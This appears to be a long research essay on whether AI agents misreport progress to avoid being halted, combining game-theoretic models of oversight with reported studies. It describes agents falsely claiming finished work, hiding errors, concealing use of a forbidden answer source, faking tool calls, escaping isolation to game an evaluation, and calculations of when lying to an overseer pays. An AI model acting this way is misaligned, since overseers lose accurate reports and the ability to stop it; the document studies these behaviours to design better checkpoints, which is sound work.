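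In a second experiment, which is closer to oversight, the model advised a vice-president who had made the original investment alone. When he proposed putting more money into a division that had done badly, the model supported him in none of 500 trials. The overall quality of its advice is harder to judge, because the paper sometimes treats the measure of support as agreement with the proposal and sometimes as agreement with reinvestment.

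Neither of two further experiments by Barkett and colleagues is convincing evidence of a sunk-cost bias, though both appear to show strong escalation. In one, pairs of models discussed the decision, and the paper reports that 99.2 percent of pairs escalated when both had equal status, compared with 46.2 percent when one was in charge. However, the paper's average allocations for the two groups cannot produce its overall average. In the other, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for over twenty years, and it gave that division 69 percent of the money on average. But the executive's stock options were tied to the division, so he had a financial reason to support it regardless of past spending.

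Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. He ran 160 trials in each of 12 conditions, varying the scenario, the personality in the prompt and whether the prompt named the bias. Mentioning a past investment changed the rate of continuing by less than 2 percentage points in every condition, compared with a human benchmark of about 35 points. He also cites a 2026 study by Pagliaro that found weak or negligible effects in eight models. But Bose told the model in each scenario that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective, whereas the overseer of a real task has to work that out from the agent's reports.

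Warning an automated overseer about such biases may not help. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three older models on a set of judgement biases that included sunk cost. A prompt designed to reduce these biases slightly lowered the models' accuracy. They pooled the results, so it is unclear whether the prompt lowered accuracy for sunk cost in particular.

Models look less rational when they have to act over many steps. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) includes a game designed to study sunk costs in people. Players fill nets and can abandon one goal for a better one. GPT-5 persisted with its current goal even more than people did, and filled fewer nets on average as a result.

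Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave models a question to research, along with a record of ten search steps that had followed a false lead. For comparison, they also gave the same models an equally long record of irrelevant searches. The false lead made eight of the nine models less likely to switch to a productive line of search. For seven of them, the drop was between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points. The eighth, Qwen3-Next, switched in 87 percent of trials after the irrelevant record and in 23.5 percent after the false lead. The past steps did not reduce the budget for new searches or bring the models closer to the answer.

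These were working agents, and they may have persisted because they used the record to decide where to look, not because they valued the effort already spent. But Xiao and Yu detected no difference between models that read the record as their own work and models that read it as a previous assistant's. An automated overseer that reads a long log of another agent's failed attempts might therefore also be slow to suggest a new approach.

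None of these experiments asked a model to follow another agent's progress and decide repeatedly whether to halt it. Conlon and Garland's method would suit such a test. Researchers could vary the hours spent and the hours remaining separately in the reports and see which affects the overseeing model's decision.

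## Using off-switch games to find when an agent has reason to report honestly

Researchers use off-switch games to work out when an agent would let an overseer stop it. The agent in these games usually wants exactly what the overseer wants, unlike the agent in the economic models, which gains from continuing. If the agent in an off-switch game is also given a gain from continuing, the game can show how large that gain can be before the agent does better by lying.

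### Why an uncertain agent defers

In *The Off-Switch Game*, the agent is considering a single action, such as moving live payments to the new service. It can act without the overseer's consent, wait for the overseer's decision, or switch itself off. Let U be the value of the action to the overseer. Both get U if the action goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't, but only the overseer knows U.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60 percent chance that U is 10 and a 40 percent chance that it is −10. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits, a rational overseer allows the action only when U is 10, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The agent gains 4 by waiting because the overseer blocks the action whenever it would do harm. An agent that already knew U would neither gain nor lose by waiting.

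The result depends on how well the overseer decides. Suppose the overseer makes the wrong choice with probability e, whatever the value of U. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting only if e is below 40 percent, the chance that the action is harmful. An agent that is 95 percent sure its action is good will wait only for an overseer who errs less than 5 percent of the time. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a driverless car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool.

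Designers cannot solve this by making the agent as uncertain as possible, because an agent that knows little about what people want is of little use to them. The result also assumes that the agent can learn about U only from the overseer's decision. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and decide for itself.

### When each side knows something different

The overseer in this game already knows everything that matters, so the agent has nothing to report. The game also ends after one decision, while the overseer of a migration decides again every hour whether to stop the agent. The two sides have the same interests, so the agent can't have a stake of its own in continuing.

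*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* drops the assumption that the overseer knows everything. In its main example, a user wants an agent to delete some files. The user's operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or version 2.0, and only the user knows which. The agent has code that works on just one version, again with equal probability, and only the agent knows which. Both sides receive the payoff shown in the table if the code runs, and 0 if it doesn't.

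| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| User has version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| User has version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always waits for permission, the user's best response is to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and to allow it on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The average payoff across the four cases is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The agent and user do better if the agent runs the code for version 1.0 without asking and asks only when it has the code for version 2.0. The user then knows that any request is for the version 2.0 code, and allows it to run only on version 2.0. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, the highest they can reach without talking. So an agent that shares all of a rational user's interests bypasses that user half the time, partly because asking only in some cases gives the user information.

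Giving the user more information can make the agent ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, a user who sees only the first digit of the version number does best with an agent that always asks. If the user sees the full number, the best agent asks about only one of the two kinds of code, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

### What messages change

If the agent in the file-deletion game can tell the user which code it has, the user can always decide correctly. The code then runs only when the versions match, and the average payoff is (3 + 5)/4 = 2. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* proves more generally that always deferring is one of the best policies when the agent can convey everything it knows. Conversely, if the user can convey everything to the agent, the agent never needs to defer.

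Between these extremes, a larger set of possible messages never lowers the best joint payoff, because the two sides can ignore the extra messages. But it can make the agent defer less. For any number of messages, there is a game in which adding one more changes the agent from always deferring to almost never deferring.

This can happen when the new message lets the agent distinguish two situations that it previously had to describe the same way. Including a third situation may have done no harm when all three shared a message, but it would now make either message misleading. The agent then does better by acting alone in the third situation. If the result carries over to progress reports, adding a fourth status code to a form with three could make an agent consult its overseer less often. Letting the agent attach everything it knows would remove its reason to bypass the overseer.

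These results concern the best pair of strategies, which requires the user to work out what a request implies. If the user ignores that implication, better information for the user can lower the joint payoff, and the agent may prefer to leave the user less informed even though they share the same interests. The analysis assumes that the user's feedback is free and that the game lasts for one round.

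### How large a stake honesty can survive

The running example fits these results when the agent has no stake in continuing. The agent can convey the task's length in one word, so reporting honestly and letting the overseer decide yields the full 1.25.

Suppose the agent again has a stake of b per hour and its first report is cheap talk. Honest reporting is an equilibrium if no agent gains by lying to an overseer who believes it.

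- **Short task:** An honest agent finishes the task and gets 10 + 5(b − 1) = 5 + 5b. If it called the task long, the overseer would halt it and the agent would get 0, so it has no reason to lie.
- **Long task:** An honest agent gets 0, because the overseer halts the task. If it calls the task short, the overseer discovers the lie after five hours, when the task has become worth finishing. The task then runs to the end, which is worth 13b − 3 to the agent.

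The agent gains from the lie when 13b is more than 3, so an honest first report is an equilibrium only if b is at most 3/13, the threshold of about 0.23 used in the earlier examples. Above that threshold, the report carries no information.

The threshold is the overseer's loss from finishing the long task (3) divided by the task's length (13 hours). It would be 4/14, or about 0.29, for a 14-hour task and 1/11, or about 0.09, for an 11-hour task. An agent with a stake of 0.2 would admit that a task needs 14 hours but lie about one that needs 11. If a task needed more than 15 hours, the overseer would discover the lie at hour 5 and halt the task. The agent would be left with 5(b − 1), which is negative for any b below 1, so even an agent with a larger stake would have reason to be honest. Testing an agent only on tasks that are obviously too long could therefore make it look more honest than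 it is.

The threshold also falls as the agent puts in more hours. Suppose the agent discovers partway through that the task is long, while the overseer still believes it is short. If the agent has already worked t hours, hiding the discovery is worth 10 + (b − 1)(13 − t) from that point on, and admitting it before hour 3 leads the overseer to halt the task.

| Hours worked at the time of the discovery | Largest b at which the agent admits it |
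|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.09 |
| 3 or more | Any b, because the overseer no longer halts the task |

An agent with a stake of 0.1 would therefore report the discovery after one hour, hide it after two and go back to reporting it from hour 3. Orlov and colleagues also found that an agent with a small enough stake provides information that helps the overseer, but their agent had verifiable evidence. The agent here cannot prove what it reports, and its stake must be small compared with the loss that an honest report would prevent.

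### Why uncertainty doesn't remove the stake

In *The Off-Switch Game*, the agent defers because it is unsure what the overseer wants, so a designer might hope that leaving the agent unsure will also make it honest. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether the finished service is worth 9 or 14 to the overseer, who does know.

If the agent admits that the task is long, the overseer stops it when the service is worth 9 and lets it finish when the service is worth 14. If the agent says the task is short, the overseer lets it finish in both cases. Lying changes the outcome only when the service is worth 9, where it gives the agent 9 − 13 + 13b = 13b − 4. Lying is therefore worthwhile when b exceeds 4/13, or about 0.31, whether the agent gives this case a 10 percent or a 90 percent chance. The probability affects the size of the expected gain or loss from lying, but not whether it is a gain or a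 loss.

The uncertain agent in *The Off-Switch Game* defers because its only goal is to benefit the overseer. If a rational overseer halts it, the agent learns that continuing would have been a mistake by its own standards. But if an agent also values running, a halt can be right for the overseer and still be a loss to the agent. The paper assumes that this conflict does not exist and that an agent's goals go wrong only because nobody can specify the right reward for every situation in advance. Training that favours longer runs could make this assumption false.

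Uncertainty could still help if training had given the agent a false belief about the overseer rather than its own stake in running. For example, an agent might prolong its work because it has learned that most users want extra checks. Telling it that this overseer doesn't want them should then change its behaviour. If it still understated the remaining work, a stake in running would be a more likely explanation, although it might also have misunderstood or disbelieved the instruction.

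### When the agent eventually wants to stop

In the running example, the agent gains the same b from every extra hour, whereas the sender in Chen and Liu's model wants the work to stop at a certain point. The receiver in that model is searching for a breakthrough that may be impossible, and can give up at any time and take a safe alternative. Only the sender knows how much the breakthrough would be worth to the receiver.

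Suppose an AI agent is looking for the cause of a crash. The cause has a 50 percent chance of being in the part of the code the agent is searching, and if it is there, the agent finds it at a rate of 10 percent an hour. The overseer can halt the search and use a workaround instead. To the overseer, a fix is worth twice as much as the workaround if the crash is minor and five times as much if it is important. To the agent, a fix is always worth three times as much as the workaround. Both discount the future by 2 percent an hour.

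With these numbers, Chen and Liu's formulas imply that the agent wants an unsuccessful search to stop after about 22 hours. The overseer would stop it after about 14 hours if the crash were known to be minor, and after about 29 if it were known to be important. The agent therefore wants more time than the overseer would allow for a minor crash, and less for an important one.

Under its best plan with at most two disclosures, the agent may admit before hour 22 that some of the minor crashes are minor. This makes an overseer who hears no such admission more hopeful, so the overseer lets the agent continue. After hour 22, the agent may confirm that some of the important crashes are important. This makes an overseer who hears no confirmation less hopeful, so the overseer stops the agent.

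Whether the agent needs to commit to this plan depends on the overseer's initial belief. An overseer who puts the chance of an important crash at one third would choose to stop at hour 22 anyway. If the overseer starts out more hopeful than that, the agent needs at most the later disclosure and can carry out its plan without commitment. If the overseer starts out less hopeful, the agent needs commitment to carry out its best plan. Without it, the agent admits minor crashes gradually in the equilibrium that Chen and Liu derive, and every unsuccessful search ends by hour 22. Gradual admission can also be part of the best committed plan if the overseer is much more impatient than the agent.

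An agent with these preferences may volunteer bad news early and good news late. An overseer could easily mistake this for balanced reporting, even though each disclosure moves the stop closer to the agent's preferred time.

### Choosing when to ask

Some recent models replace the progress report with a request for a check. In *The Oversight Game*, the agent chooses at each step whether to act or ask, and the overseer simultaneously chooses whether to trust the agent or check it. A check happens only if the agent asks and the overseer has chosen to check. The overseer can then approve the action, replace it or shut the agent down.

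The main theorem gives two conditions under which an agent that gains by acting instead of asking cannot make the overseer worse off. First, the game must have a potential, a single function that changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes strategy. Second, the potential must account for any gain the overseer gets from being asked. Both conditions hold if the two sides have identical payoffs.

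Any stake in continuing can break the first condition. In a single step where a check always halts the task, suppose continuing is worth U to the overseer and U + B to the agent. If the agent asks and the overseer checks, the agent could gain U + B by acting instead, or the overseer could gain U by trusting instead. Either change lets the task continue, and once it does, a change by the other player affects neither payoff. The potential would therefore have to rise by both U + B and U, which is possible only if B is 0.

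*The Oversight Game* also offers weaker guarantees for payoffs that nearly coincide. If the two sides' payoffs never differ by more than δ, and the agent prefers acting to asking by more than 2δ, the overseer also prefers acting. In the running example with b at 0.2, the payoffs differ by at most 13 × 0.2 = 2.6. The guarantee covers finishing a short task, which is worth 6 to the agent, more than the required 2 × 2.6 = 5.2. But to use this guarantee, an overseer must know how strongly the agent prefers to act, and the agent has a reason to exaggerate that.

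Another guarantee applies if each side's reward at every step is a shared amount plus a private amount no larger than κ. In that case, an agent that gains by acting instead of asking lowers the overseer's payoff by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on the next step's reward relative to the current one. On a long task γ is close to 1. If γ is 0.99, the limit is 400κ, so even a small private reward at each step can allow a large loss.

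The paper's experiments used a shared reward that penalised unsafe actions, asking and checking. In a simple grid world, the agent's original route crossed lava that the researchers added after training. The overseer could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one, but the agent and overseer still learned to reach the goal without touching the lava.

In the other experiment, which involved no people, two copies of a language model with about 30 billion parameters played the agent and the overseer in simulated tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. After training, the agent asked at 99.4 percent of risky steps and 3.9 percent of safe ones, and the overseer chose to check at 99.8 percent of risky steps and 2.7 percent of safe ones. The models had learned to coordinate, but the experiment did not test honesty. The agent had nothing to hide, because training rewarded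 both models for the same outcomes and both received a description of the situation.

### When an honest warning has no effect

An agent with no stake may also fail to warn its overseer. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* describes a coding agent that proposes to rewrite a login module for a non-technical chief executive. The rewrite is worth 430 if it is clean and −840 if it exposes a hidden bug. The agent knows whether it will expose a bug. The executive puts the chance at 30 percent, so she expects the rewrite to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49.

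Asking her to check lowers the payoff by 100. If she treats the request as routine, her estimate stays at 49 and she lets the rewrite go ahead. The agent expects this, so it doesn't ask, and the bug reaches users. If both understand that the agent asks only when it has found a bug, she halts the rewrite as soon as it asks.

The agent also sees a 50 percent chance that the executive cares enough about reliability to halt a buggy rewrite. When there is a bug, a request that she takes seriously is worth 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 on average. The paper assumes shared payoffs, but the same calculation can be applied to an agent with a stake in continuing. If the agent lost B whenever she halted it, asking would be worthwhile only if 0.5 × (840 − B) were more than 100, so B would have to be below 640. An agent with a moderate stake might therefore still warn honestly about serious harm, provided the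 overseer would act on the warning.

An overseer who ignores requests at first can learn to take them seriously. In the repeated version of the model, the executive may become suspicious after seeing enough login failures, even without a warning from the agent. The agent can speed this up by asking whenever it knows of a bug. She ignores the first request, but from the next round onward she understands what it meant. The paper suggests keeping requests rare so that they remain informative, since she would learn nothing from them if the agent asked before every action.

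The paper fully solves only the one-round game and leaves open the best policy over many rounds. The model also carries no work over from one round to the next, so it cannot represent an agent that discovers a problem two hours into a migration, when the work already done has made an honest report less attractive to it than at the start.

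## Checking the predictions against how AI agents report

An agent with a stake in continuing would sometimes send false progress reports, but so would an agent without one, because it can make mistakes. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that added four to-do files to a project that already had six, then reported that the total had risen from 6 to 14, an error that did not make the work look better.

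An agent may also be overconfident. In another case from the same paper, an agent tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real program, and the test passed in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that the plugin should now start normally, but when the user tried it, the program hung.

A third possibility is that training rewarded reports that look good. The agent would then inflate its reports whether or not anyone could halt the task. An agent trying to avoid a halt should instead inflate more when the overseer can stop it, and most when the overseer is close to doing so. The two explanations overlap, because an agent that tries to avoid a halt probably learned to do so in training.

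### How feedback on partial evidence inflates reports

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Evaluators compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developers train the language model to score well on the reward model. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask in *When Your AIs Deceive You* what happens when the evaluators see only part of what an agent did.

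In the main example, an agent installs software and can keep error messages out of the log that the evaluator reads. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6 to the user, skipping it is worth 0, a visible failure is worth −2, and a hidden failure is worth −4 because the user discovers it later. Half of all installations fail. If the log doesn't mention the installation, the evaluator thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the agent hid a failure and a 75 percent chance that it skipped the step. The evaluator therefore values the missing entry at −1, which is better than a visible failure.

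| What the agent does | Average value to the user | Average value as the evaluator sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 2 | 2 |
| Installs and hides errors | 1 | 2.5 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −1 |

Training on the evaluator's choices favours hiding errors as long as the evaluator thinks the chance of a hidden failure is below 50 percent when the log is empty.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The agent makes the evaluator overestimate its work more than it would under the best policy, and so looks better. They also define overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is. For example, it might produce a long log that the evaluator would rather not read, because a suspicious evaluator would take a short log as a sign of skipped work.

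Their main theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same log. If training then selects a policy that is not truly the best, and the best policy would not have looked equally good, the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is that

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate.

The selected policy has a lower true value than the best one but a higher apparent value, so it must have a larger average overestimate or a smaller average underestimate.

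In simulations with an artificial evaluator, the trained agent switched between hiding and showing errors exactly where the theory predicted. But the agent only chose from a handful of commands and wrote no reports. Lang and colleagues also assume that what the evaluator sees depends only on what happened, not on what the agent writes about it. Applying their result to progress reports is therefore an inference, but a plausible one, because a written claim is easier to exaggerate than a log.

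The theory differs from Bayesian persuasion in what it assumes the reader knows. In the example, the trained agent never skips the installation, so every empty log means the agent hid a failure. An evaluator who knew this would value an empty log at −4, and the agent would gain nothing by hiding errors. Lang and colleagues note that an ideal evaluator who knew the agent's policy would make no mistakes on average. Deceptive inflation therefore requires a reader who misjudges the evidence, while Bayesian persuasion works even on a reader who judges it correctly. Deceptive inflation also doesn't depend on the possibility of being stopped, since an agent that learned to inflate its reports in training may keep doing so for an overseer who cannot stop it.

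Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, tested the effect of such training on three small language models. The models answered search questions, were rewarded only for task success, and had access to a forbidden source of correct answers. They used this source less than 1 percent of the time before training and at least 99.7 percent of the time afterwards. The share of cases in which they used it and presented the answer as the result of an ordinary web search rose from almost zero to between 5 and 15 percent.

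The paper says that training drove deception to nearly 100 percent on all its tasks, but its results contradict this. In a role-playing test of whether agents admit hidden mistakes and motives, the rate for the largest model fell from 69 to 31 percent. Rewarding visible success reliably led the models to break the rule in the search task, but had a much weaker effect on whether they lied about it.

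One remedy, suggested in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), is to train the reward model only on what the evaluator saw, so that the model doesn't attribute the evaluator's judgements to events the evaluator didn't know about.

### How often agents overclaim

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve recent models to review collections of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service. Each collection was small enough for the models to process in full. In their instructions, the researchers did not pressure the agents to exaggerate and asked them to explain how they had scoped the review. The researchers then compared each agent's report with a record of the files it had opened. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line that appeared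 nowhere else.

In 67.9 percent of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. The agent claimed the review was complete in 52.8 percent of these incomplete reviews, didn't mention the gap in 27.5 percent, and disclosed it in 19.6 percent. Every model misled the user in more than half of its incomplete reviews, with rates from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6-luna. Reviews that the agent falsely claimed were complete missed 58 percent of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32 percent for reviews that covered every file.

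Miscounting does not explain these results well. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed to have reviewed everything about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. An agent that had lost count would presumably make that claim more often when it had little left to read.

Avoiding a halt is also a poor explanation, because these were final reports. An agent that wanted to keep running would have done better to admit that some files were unread and go on reading them. The results fit better with an agent that seeks approval for its work, perhaps because training rewarded work that looked finished.

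Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways training could have this effect, though they tested neither. Graders may have preferred convincing summaries to honest ones. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did the work they reported. In that case, training would have rewarded claiming to have done the work as much as doing it, and the difference between the two would appear only on harder tasks.

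They also report that OpenAI blamed false claims by an earlier model, o3, on graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews. These rates may not apply to other tasks, because the researchers made the reviews demanding after simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour.

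Developers publish their own measurements in the system cards that accompany new models. According to the website Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic asked its models to summarise a coding session with failing tests and missing features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2 percent of the time, while the newer Claude Fable 5 did so only 4.6 percent of the time. Yet in the tests by Smyth and colleagues, Fable 5 falsely claimed full coverage in 39 of its 53 incomplete reviews.

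The difference may arise because failing tests appear in the session record, whereas an agent notices an unread file only if it compares what it has read with the full list. Fable 5 may have learned to report the failures it sees without learning to look for what it has left out.

False reports are also common in everyday use. Yang and colleagues sampled 435 work reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2 percent of them. They separately studied 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after users challenged them, and found that 69.3 percent overstated what the work had achieved. That share may exaggerate the bias towards success, because users are more likely to challenge a claim when something the agent said would work fails.

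After a challenge, users sent an average of 4.3 more messages (median 3) before the matter was settled, and the agents spent an average of 12.7 minutes on it (median 5.6). These figures measure the trouble a false report causes once a user has noticed it, but not how often users interrupt agents mid-task or whether a favourable report makes them less likely to do so.

Agents also overclaim on easy tasks. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports results from AppWorld, a set of simulated tasks in personal apps. Among agents that explicitly signalled completion, 75.8 percent of failures ended with a false claim of success. Easier tasks had higher rates of false success because agents claimed to be finished after little exploration, which suggests overconfidence. Language models acting as judges were little better than chance at telling success from failure in these tasks.

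These comparisons depend on accurate records. A log is verifiable evidence in the economic sense only if the agent cannot alter it, and an agent may be able to do so. In 2026, OpenAI agents that should have been running in isolation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to game a cybersecurity evaluation. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

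### A false report of "Done"

In one case that Yang and colleagues reconstructed from SWE-chat, an agent did real work but gave a false report. A user wanted it to update a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before it enters a project. The agent merged the necessary changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done".

The user then saw that the pull request still showed conflicts and questioned the report. The agent tried uploading the work under the branch name it thought the pull request used, but nothing changed. It eventually found that it had been uploading to the project's main repository, while the pull request used a contributor's separate copy. It uploaded the work to that copy and confirmed that the pull request was up to date.

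The agent had done most of the work but had not checked that the work had reached the right place. Error or overconfidence would explain the report, but an attempt to avoid being stopped would not, because the agent wrote "Done", which meant that no further work was needed. The user discovered the problem only because the pull request page showed information that the agent had not written.

### Promised and actual methods

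*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) compares the methods that models agree to use with those they actually use. Six older models had to check 50 files and could either open them individually or process them in one batch. Under the default instructions, no model opened the files individually in any of 60 sessions. In all ten of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to open them individually but used the batch method. Shin defines the compliance gap as the rate of promised compliance minus the rate of actual compliance, so Claude Sonnet 4's gap was 100 percentage points.

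It is unclear how much of this gap reflects disobedience. The paper quotes the default instruction as "check these files", which on its own doesn't rule out reading them in a batch. When the instruction explicitly prohibited batch reading, four of the six models obeyed in at least 90 percent of sessions.

In other tasks, the models almost always obeyed an instruction to record a reason for each decision (97 percent) but rarely obeyed one to mask personal data before analysing it (4 percent). Shin attributes this to training that rewards detailed text but doesn't check the procedure behind it. Lang and colleagues make a similar argument. The explanation is plausible, but these experiments compared tasks, not training methods.

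Shin interprets the models' statements as Bayesian persuasion. On this reading, training has selected the text that best convinces users that the model complied. But in Bayesian persuasion the receiver knows the sender's policy. If a model always promises to open files individually and never does, a user who knows this learns nothing from the promise. The promise can influence only a user who believes it, so cheap talk with a trusting receiver describes these statements better.

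Shin's test of human readers also provides little support for the persuasion account. Nine people read the models' text without seeing the tool records. By majority vote, they failed to recognise any of the 15 sessions in which the model had complied. If the text were persuasive, they should at least have believed the models that were telling the truth.

### Tests with a known best strategy

Economic theory sometimes gives the sender's best strategy exactly, so researchers can check whether a language model finds it. Hasani Balyani and colleagues ran one such check in their cheap-talk experiments and found predictable exaggeration.

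He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, gave models the theory of Bayesian persuasion and the numbers they needed to apply it. In one example, a seller tells a buyer to assume that the seller will lie about a bad car 80 percent of the time and otherwise admit that it is bad. If good and bad cars are equally common, a buyer who believes this puts the chance that a praised car is good at 56 percent (0.5/0.9).

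With this help, GPT-5 persuaded other language models to accept its proposal in 98 percent of cases, compared with 63 percent when it used a simple conversational approach. The models can therefore use such a strategy when instructed, but the experiment didn't test whether they would do so without instruction. The experiment also had no commitment device, so the buyer had only the seller's word for the 20 percent and could ignore it if sceptical.

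Cheng and You discuss a case closer to a supervised task, in which a hidden state changes at a random moment and the receiver does what the sender wants until the change seems too likely. The sender's best strategy is to say nothing until the receiver is about to change course, and then to release information a little at a time, which is called pipetting. But nobody can calculate the best argument in the debates Cheng and You used in their experiments, and none of these experiments let the receiver halt the sender's work.

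### Evidence for each prediction

Overstated progress has the most direct evidence of the three behaviours that the economic models predict. But most of that evidence concerns false claims that a task is complete, and an agent that wanted to keep running would have more reason to say "almost done". Agents also withhold unfavourable information, as in the reviews that didn't mention unread files. These studies did not examine whether agents time their disclosures to avoid being stopped, which is the more distinctive prediction.

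There is no direct evidence that agents emphasise past work to keep a task running. Experiments on sunk-cost bias in language models tested the models' own decisions, not what they write to influence an overseer. Some language models have resisted being shut down in other experiments, but this doesn't show that they distort progress reports to avoid it.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

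A direct test would compare reports on the same work when a halt is possible and when it is not. Researchers could let an agent work on a migration and save its complete state at several points. They would then start many copies from each point, with instructions that differ only in one short passage. One group would read that an engineer uses the progress reports to decide whether to end the task. The other would read that the reports go into an archive that nobody opens until the task is over. Every copy would write a report before doing any more work, so true progress would be identical in both groups.

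Both groups would also learn the payoffs from the running example, under which an engineer would end the task if they believed more than 10 hours remained. To find the true number of hours left, the researchers would let some copies finish and record how long they took. Inflation is the true number minus the reported number.

| Explanation | Reports only archived | Halt possible | Effect of being near the threshold |
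|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Mistakes in both directions | Same | None |
| Overconfidence | Too few hours reported | Same | None |
| Training that rewards good-looking reports | Too few hours reported | Same, or more inflation if the agent expects a reader | None |
| Avoiding a halt | Accurate | Too few hours reported | Most inflation when slightly more than 10 hours remain |

With 8 hours left, an honest report would not lead the engineer to halt the task, so the agent has no reason to mislead. With 12 hours left, slightly understating the remaining time could save the task. With 25 hours left, the agent would need to tell a much larger lie, which the engineer would probably discover while halting was still worthwhile.

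Real agents may inflate their progress for several reasons at once. Suppose that with 12 hours of work left, the agents understate the remaining work by 2 hours when their reports are only archived and by 5 hours when a halt is possible. Overconfidence or training could explain the first 2 hours, and the other 3 would be a response to the possible halt.

Archiving the reports removes the reader as well as the threat of a halt, so a third group should have an engineer who reads every report immediately but cannot stop the task. If this group inflates its reports as much as the group that faces a halt, the agents are responding to having a reader and not to the engineer's power to stop them.

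The researchers should record:

- the reported hours left and percentage complete, compared with the true figures;
- which failed tests the report mentions and which it leaves out;
- how much the report says about work already done;
- a forecast from a separate copy of the agent, whose instructions say only that the researchers will score its accuracy;
- whether an engineer who sees only the report would end the task.

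The separate forecast helps distinguish what the agent expects from what it chooses to report. An overconfident agent would give a low figure in both places, while one trying to avoid being stopped would give an accurate forecast and a low report. The researchers could score many reports for false claims with an automated detector such as the one by Yang and colleagues. It found 87 percent of the unfaithful claims that the paper's authors had identified, and 91 percent of its alarms were correct.

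Reports from a single moment cannot reveal pipetting. To test for it, the researchers would let the agents keep working while a server posted bad news at random times, and check whether the agents volunteered further problems mostly right after it.

The test would need many runs. Suppose half of the agents falsely claim to be nearly finished when they cannot be stopped, and 60 percent do when they can. By the usual statistical standards, the researchers would need nearly 400 independent reports in each group to detect this difference reliably. Copies from the same saved point share a history, so the sample should also include many different tasks.

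It is a serious problem if an agent suspects that the mention of a halt is a test of its honesty, because it may then report more truthfully than in ordinary use, and the experiment would miss the effect. Smyth and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by giving neutral instructions and asking no questions afterwards. The researchers could also place the passage about halting among ordinary project instructions and separately analyse runs in which the agent's reasoning mentions a test, though an agent may recognise a test without mentioning it.

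The possibility of a halt may also make an agent more careful, because someone will act on its report. This would reduce overconfidence and could hide an attempt to persuade. The researchers can check for this effect in the reports with 8 hours left, where the agent has no reason to mislead. If those reports become more accurate when a halt is possible, the researchers can allow for a similar improvement near the threshold.

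An agent might also inflate its reports because it wants the migration finished, even if it has no stake in running longer. Another version of the experiment would test this by having a second agent complete the saved work after a halt. If the inflation disappeared, the first agent probably wanted the task completed, whereas if it persisted, the agent more likely had a stake in running longer.

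## Designing checkpoints

A checkpoint is a planned moment when the overseer reviews the work and decides whether it continues. The following procedure for designing one is based on the models, although applying them to AI agents is still an inference.

1. Find the hour after which the truth about the task would no longer change the decision.
2. Place a check before that hour.
3. Write down, before the run starts, what the agent must show and which result leads to a halt.
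4. Use evidence that the agent did not select.
5. Decide only on the cost and value of the work that remains.
6. Record every estimate, so that later reports can be scored against what happened.

### When to look

In the running example, from hour 3 onward, finding out that the task is long no longer affects whether it continues. A check at hour 4 could reveal this, but the task would still run to the end.

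Suppose a check at hour s, before hour 3, shows for certain whether the task is short or long. One task in four is short and yields 5. The others are long, and the overseer halts them after losing s on each. Starting the task is therefore worth

0.25 × 5 − 0.75 × s = 1.25 − 0.75s.

Starting a task is worth 0.5 if the check is at hour 1, and nothing if it is at one hour and forty minutes. A check at hour 2 would still lead the overseer to halt a long task, but it comes too late to make starting worthwhile. An overseer who initially thinks a long task is less likely can check later. If only half of all tasks are long, letting every task run is worth 1, and a check at hour s raises this to 2.5 − 0.5s for any s before hour 3.

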